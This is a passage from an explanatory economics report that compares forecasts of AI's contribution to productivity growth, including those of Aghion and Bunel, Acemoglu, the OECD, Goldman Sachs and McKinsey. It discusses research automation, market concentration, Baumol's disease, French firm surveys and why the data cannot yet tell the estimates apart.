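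Acemoglu remained sceptical in 2026. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026), a *Fortune* interview from June, presents him as thinking that most of what people read about AI is wrong. In October he debated the subject online with the economist Joshua Gans. In his opening post, reproduced in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but argued that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence", whereas real intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. This argument is consistent with his expectation that AI will save less on open-ended work, but it does not give a new estimate of those savings. In November, the MIT Stone Center was still using his 2024 paper for its comparison with Aghion and Bunel.

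## What could push growth above or below the estimates

Aghion and Bunel say their estimates could be too low if AI helps people find new ideas, or too high if dominant technology firms keep out competitors. Their note does not mention a third possibility, that workers and spending will move towards industries that AI improves little.

### New ideas and permanent growth

The theory behind the first point comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In their simplest model of research, productivity depends on the stock of ideas, and researchers add to that stock by performing many tasks, such as collecting data, solving equations and running experiments. Automating a research task can raise the growth rate because it brings more new ideas every year, whereas automating a factory task raises output once.

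The rise need not last, however. Aghion and colleagues treat research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, since no amount of calculation replaces a missing experiment. If steady growth also requires ever more research, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only for a time. Growth stays higher only if AI keeps taking over further tasks, so that the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. Then

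long-run growth = (growth in the number of researchers + growth in their effectiveness from automation) ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ is lower the harder new ideas become to find.

For example, suppose research must expand by 3% a year to keep productivity growing at 1%, so that 1 − φ equals 3. Raising growth permanently to 1.3% would require research to expand by 3.9% a year, and automation would have to supply the extra 0.9 points every year. A one-time 30% increase in the effectiveness of research would also raise growth to 1.3% at first, but only about 0.2 of the extra 0.3 points would remain after ten years, and growth would eventually return to 1%. Aghion and Bunel describe the effect of AI on ideas as permanent, which under these assumptions is true only if the automation of research never stops.

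Slow steps in research also limit the gain. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials. Identifying several million candidates is not enough, because someone still has to test them. If a project takes six months of design and four of testing, an AI that designs instantly shortens it from ten months to four. Research then goes two and a half times as fast, and no improvement in design can make it go faster. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth. Good ideas may also be running out, and they write that a better searcher would not change which ideas there are to find.

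Jones and Tonetti (2026) suggest that automation could raise growth by more than Aghion and Bunel estimate. In the American industries they studied, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Productivity at a task therefore grows faster once machines take it over, so even a single round of automation can raise productivity growth for a long time.

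### Aghion's 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points

In 2024, Aghion and Bunel gave no figure for the effect of ideas and called it difficult to quantify. Aghion began to give one in 2026. On 12 June he told an investment forum that AI would add 0.3 to 0.4 points of growth "forever", according to Lin's *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring, fighting for European innovation* (2026). Four days later, in Barcelona, he spoke of 0.3 points a year continuing beyond the first decade, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026). By September his figure was "at least another 0.4", in a speech covered by Caixin Global's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026). Adding 0.4 to the central case of 0.68 gives 1.08 points a year.

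None of these accounts explains where the 0.4-point figure comes from, so, unlike the 0.68, it has no inputs to check. If new ideas now raise productivity by 1% a year, adding 0.4 points within the coming decade would require research to produce ideas 40% faster almost at once. Although the effect would be permanent, at 0.4 points a year it would take about 17 years to add as much to productivity as the central case adds in ten.

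AI is entering research. Bergeaud (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle au service de l'innovation*, counted American patents that cite at least one scientific paper on AI. Their share rose from almost nothing before 2010 to about 5% in 2022, and they receive nearly twice as many citations as other patents of the same month and technical class. Three quarters of them concern computing, though, and Bergeaud cautions that the comparison can't show whether AI made the research better, because ambitious projects may be more likely to use it.

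By 2026, AI was also proving new theorems and designing proteins. For example, the copy of the Aghion, Jones and Jones chapter on Charles Jones's website has a note beside a faulty step in a proof about explosive growth. In it, Jones thanks the economist Phil Trammell for a correct proof and links to what he calls an elegant one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. But a theorem adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make something, and a new protein must go through years of testing before it becomes a drug. Such results show that AI can do parts of research, but not how many more usable ideas the economy gets from each researcher. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that economists disagree even on whether AI counts as an input to the production of knowledge.

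### Dominant firms and the entry of new ones

The argument about competition draws on the spread of computers in the United States. Firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart were quick to exploit computers, and productivity grew faster as they expanded. They also bought other companies and came to dominate their markets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* summarises Aghion's evidence that the creation of new firms fell sharply after 2000, while the average mark-up of prices over costs rose. The average rose because firms with high mark-ups gained market share, while most firms did not raise theirs.

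Newcomers competing with a large, efficient firm can expect little profit, so fewer try, and the large firm has less reason to keep innovating. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) describes this as a central contradiction in his theory of growth, because the prospect of monopoly profits motivates innovators, but they can later use those profits to keep others out.

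Aghion and Bunel cite two papers for the link to slower growth, *A theory of falling growth and rising rents* (2023), which Aghion wrote with four co-authors, and Maarten De Ridder's *Market power and innovation in the intangible economy* (2024). They also mention two rival explanations of the slowdown: official statistics may miss much of the benefit of digital technology, or the new products may mainly have improved people's entertainment.

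With computers, productivity growth rose for about a decade before it fell. If AI followed the same course, most of the damage from market power would come after the ten years that the estimates cover. Aghion and Bunel fear it will come sooner because large technology firms already dominate the supply of data and computing power, and can keep out newcomers from the start. They do not estimate how much growth would be lost. If market power caused the whole 0.4-point shortfall in American productivity growth after the computer wave, and AI brought a similar shortfall immediately, it would halve the 0.8-point gain at the low end of the historical estimate.

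Bunel has since described a more mixed situation, in testimony to French deputies on 8 April 2026 published in the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi* (2026). He said the French competition authority warns that the AI market is highly concentrated and that the same firms operate at several stages of it, but the OECD finds lively competition between AI models, more than between search engines when Google came to dominate them. Bunel added that rivals trail the best models by only two or three months and that many users switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. The OECD is concerned instead about chips, where Nvidia has what he called a world monopoly, and he thought regulators should act there rather than concentrate on language models.

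Competition between models should keep AI cheap for the firms that use it, which weakens one part of the argument. Aghion still worries about dominance further up the supply chain, and in an interview with Partridge, *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, he named chips and Amazon and Microsoft's position in cloud computing. Competition between models also does little to prevent dominance in the industries that use AI. At the April hearing, Laure Baquero, a forecaster at the French unemployment insurance body Unédic, said the firms adopting AI fastest and most effectively were already the most productive. Their lead may therefore grow, as Walmart's did with computers.

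### Shifts towards industries that AI improves little

When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, but customers may not buy enough extra output to keep all its workers busy. Some of them move to industries where productivity grows slowly, which then make up a larger share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's disease. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence promises and perils for productivity and broad based economic growth* (2024) warns of a new form of it. AI affects knowledge-intensive services most, and because these services are highly productive, a fall in their share of employment would lower average productivity. The OECD post cites earlier work by Aghion, Céline Antonin and Bunel for the comparison, so Aghion and Bunel knew of the problem.

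A simple example shows when it matters. Suppose that AI doubles productivity in an industry that employs half of all workers and changes nothing in the other half:

- If people keep dividing their spending equally between the two, total output rises by 41%.
- If people want the two products in fixed proportions, and workers can change industry, output rises by 33%.
- If people want fixed proportions and workers can't move, useful output does not rise at all, because the unimproved industry limits how much of the other product anyone wants.

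The OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief account for uneven gains across industries in their estimates. They first predict each industry's gain with a version of Acemoglu's formula that includes projected adoption rates. Then they combine the industries in a model of the whole economy in which prices, spending and employment respond to the uneven gains. Their 2024 estimates ranged from 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. A later summary, quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9.

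Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, study 65 American industries and again estimate gains of up to 0.9 points. They find that the drag from Baumol's disease stays small if customers switch readily to products that have become cheaper, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries. Aghion and Bunel's omission of this drag is therefore less serious than the first two omissions. It could still matter in the early years, because an office worker needs time to retrain as a nurse or an electrician.

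### Other forecasts

The best-known private-sector forecasts date from 2023. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. The consultancy McKinsey put the gain from generative AI at 0.1 to 0.6 points a year up to 2040. The table converts TFP figures into labour productivity figures using the long-run multiplier of 1.5.

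| Forecast | As published (pp a year) | Period | As labour productivity (pp a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07, TFP | Ten years | 0.1 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 0.1 to 0.6, labour productivity | To 2040 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| OECD economists, 2025 | 0.3 to 0.9, TFP | Ten years | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central case | 0.68, TFP | Ten years | 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About 1.5, labour productivity | Ten years from widespread adoption | 1.5 |
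| Aghion, September 2026 | 1.08, including ideas | Ten years | 1.6 |

The last conversion assumes that Aghion's additional 0.4 points are also TFP. The estimates also cover different periods. Goldman Sachs starts counting only once AI is in widespread use, so its forecast could be right even if little happens before 2030, and McKinsey averages over a longer period than the others. Aghion and Bunel's central case is slightly above the middle of the OECD range. Acemoglu's estimate is well below that range, although the OECD economists use a version of his method.

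### What firms report

French firms have taken up AI quickly. Between February and April 2026, the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms in industries that make up roughly half of the economy. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI. Other surveys found far lower rates of 18% and 24%, probably in part because the Banque de France survey includes experimental use and excludes the smallest firms.

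Most AI use by firms is shallow. Among firms that use AI, 74% use it mainly in support functions such as marketing, administration and accounting, and only 14% mainly in production. Among firms using generative AI, the share reporting that it raised their productivity over the past three years is 31 percentage points higher than the share reporting a fall. Only 6% describe the gain as significant. Of the firms that use AI or plan to in 2026, however, 60% expect it to raise productivity in the next three years, and 17% expect a significant gain.

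The 31% falls to 22% when measured against all firms, including those that don't use AI. Genre and Parpais compare this with 9% in a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia a few months earlier. France therefore does not appear to be behind on this measure.

The survey counts the firms that gained productivity from AI but does not measure how much they gained, so the firms' answers are compatible with both small and large effects on growth. If 22% of firms had gained 1% on average over the three years, and all firms were the same size, AI would have added about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If they had gained 10%, it would have added about 0.7 points.

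### National figures and the dispute over AI's part in them

French data do not yet show a wave of faster productivity growth. Cette and Chaney (2025) describe labour productivity as slowing in most countries and falling in France. According to Alternatives économiques' *L'Économie française est-elle condamnée à stagner ?* (2025), French productivity was still about 5% below its pre-Covid trend, because firms had created many jobs while output grew little. Making up that 5% would take five years of gains at 1.0 point a year, the central estimate after conversion to labour productivity.

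Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to faster productivity growth in America. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that AI already has a material effect on the official figures. Labour productivity outside farming grew by an average of 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 percentage points faster than from 2012 to 2017. They attribute half of that growth, and half of the acceleration (about 0.6 points), to software and software research and development. But much software contains no AI, and the period begins five years before ChatGPT was released, so the estimate reflects the digital economy as a whole more than the technology whose effects Aghion and Bunel forecast.

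Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on economics, finds some signs that AI has raised productivity but calls them debatable and small (Furman 2026, *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA*, a French translation of his November essay). The clear effects so far are on demand. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The data centre effect is small because most of the equipment is imported.

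This extra demand makes the productivity data harder to interpret. Busier firms often produce more with the staff they already have, so measured productivity rises even if AI has made nobody better at their work. The reverse would happen in a slump. Furman calculates that if the boom ended, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, which is almost as much as the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

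The difference between 0.07 and 0.68 points a year is too small to detect in a few years of data. After three years, it changes the level of productivity by less than 2%. Suppose that productivity growth in a given year is typically 1 point above or below its average. A three-year average then has a typical error of about 0.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Even if the yearly errors were independent, it would take about eleven years for the difference to be twice the error. This also assumes that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which they do not, as France's 5% shortfall since the pandemic illustrates.

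The gains may also arrive unevenly. Genre and Parpais suggest that the costs of adopting AI and reorganising work could at first cancel out the savings, and that firms may use AI to make their services better, which official statistics capture poorly, instead of producing more. If so, low growth in the first years would not rule out a large gain by 2034.
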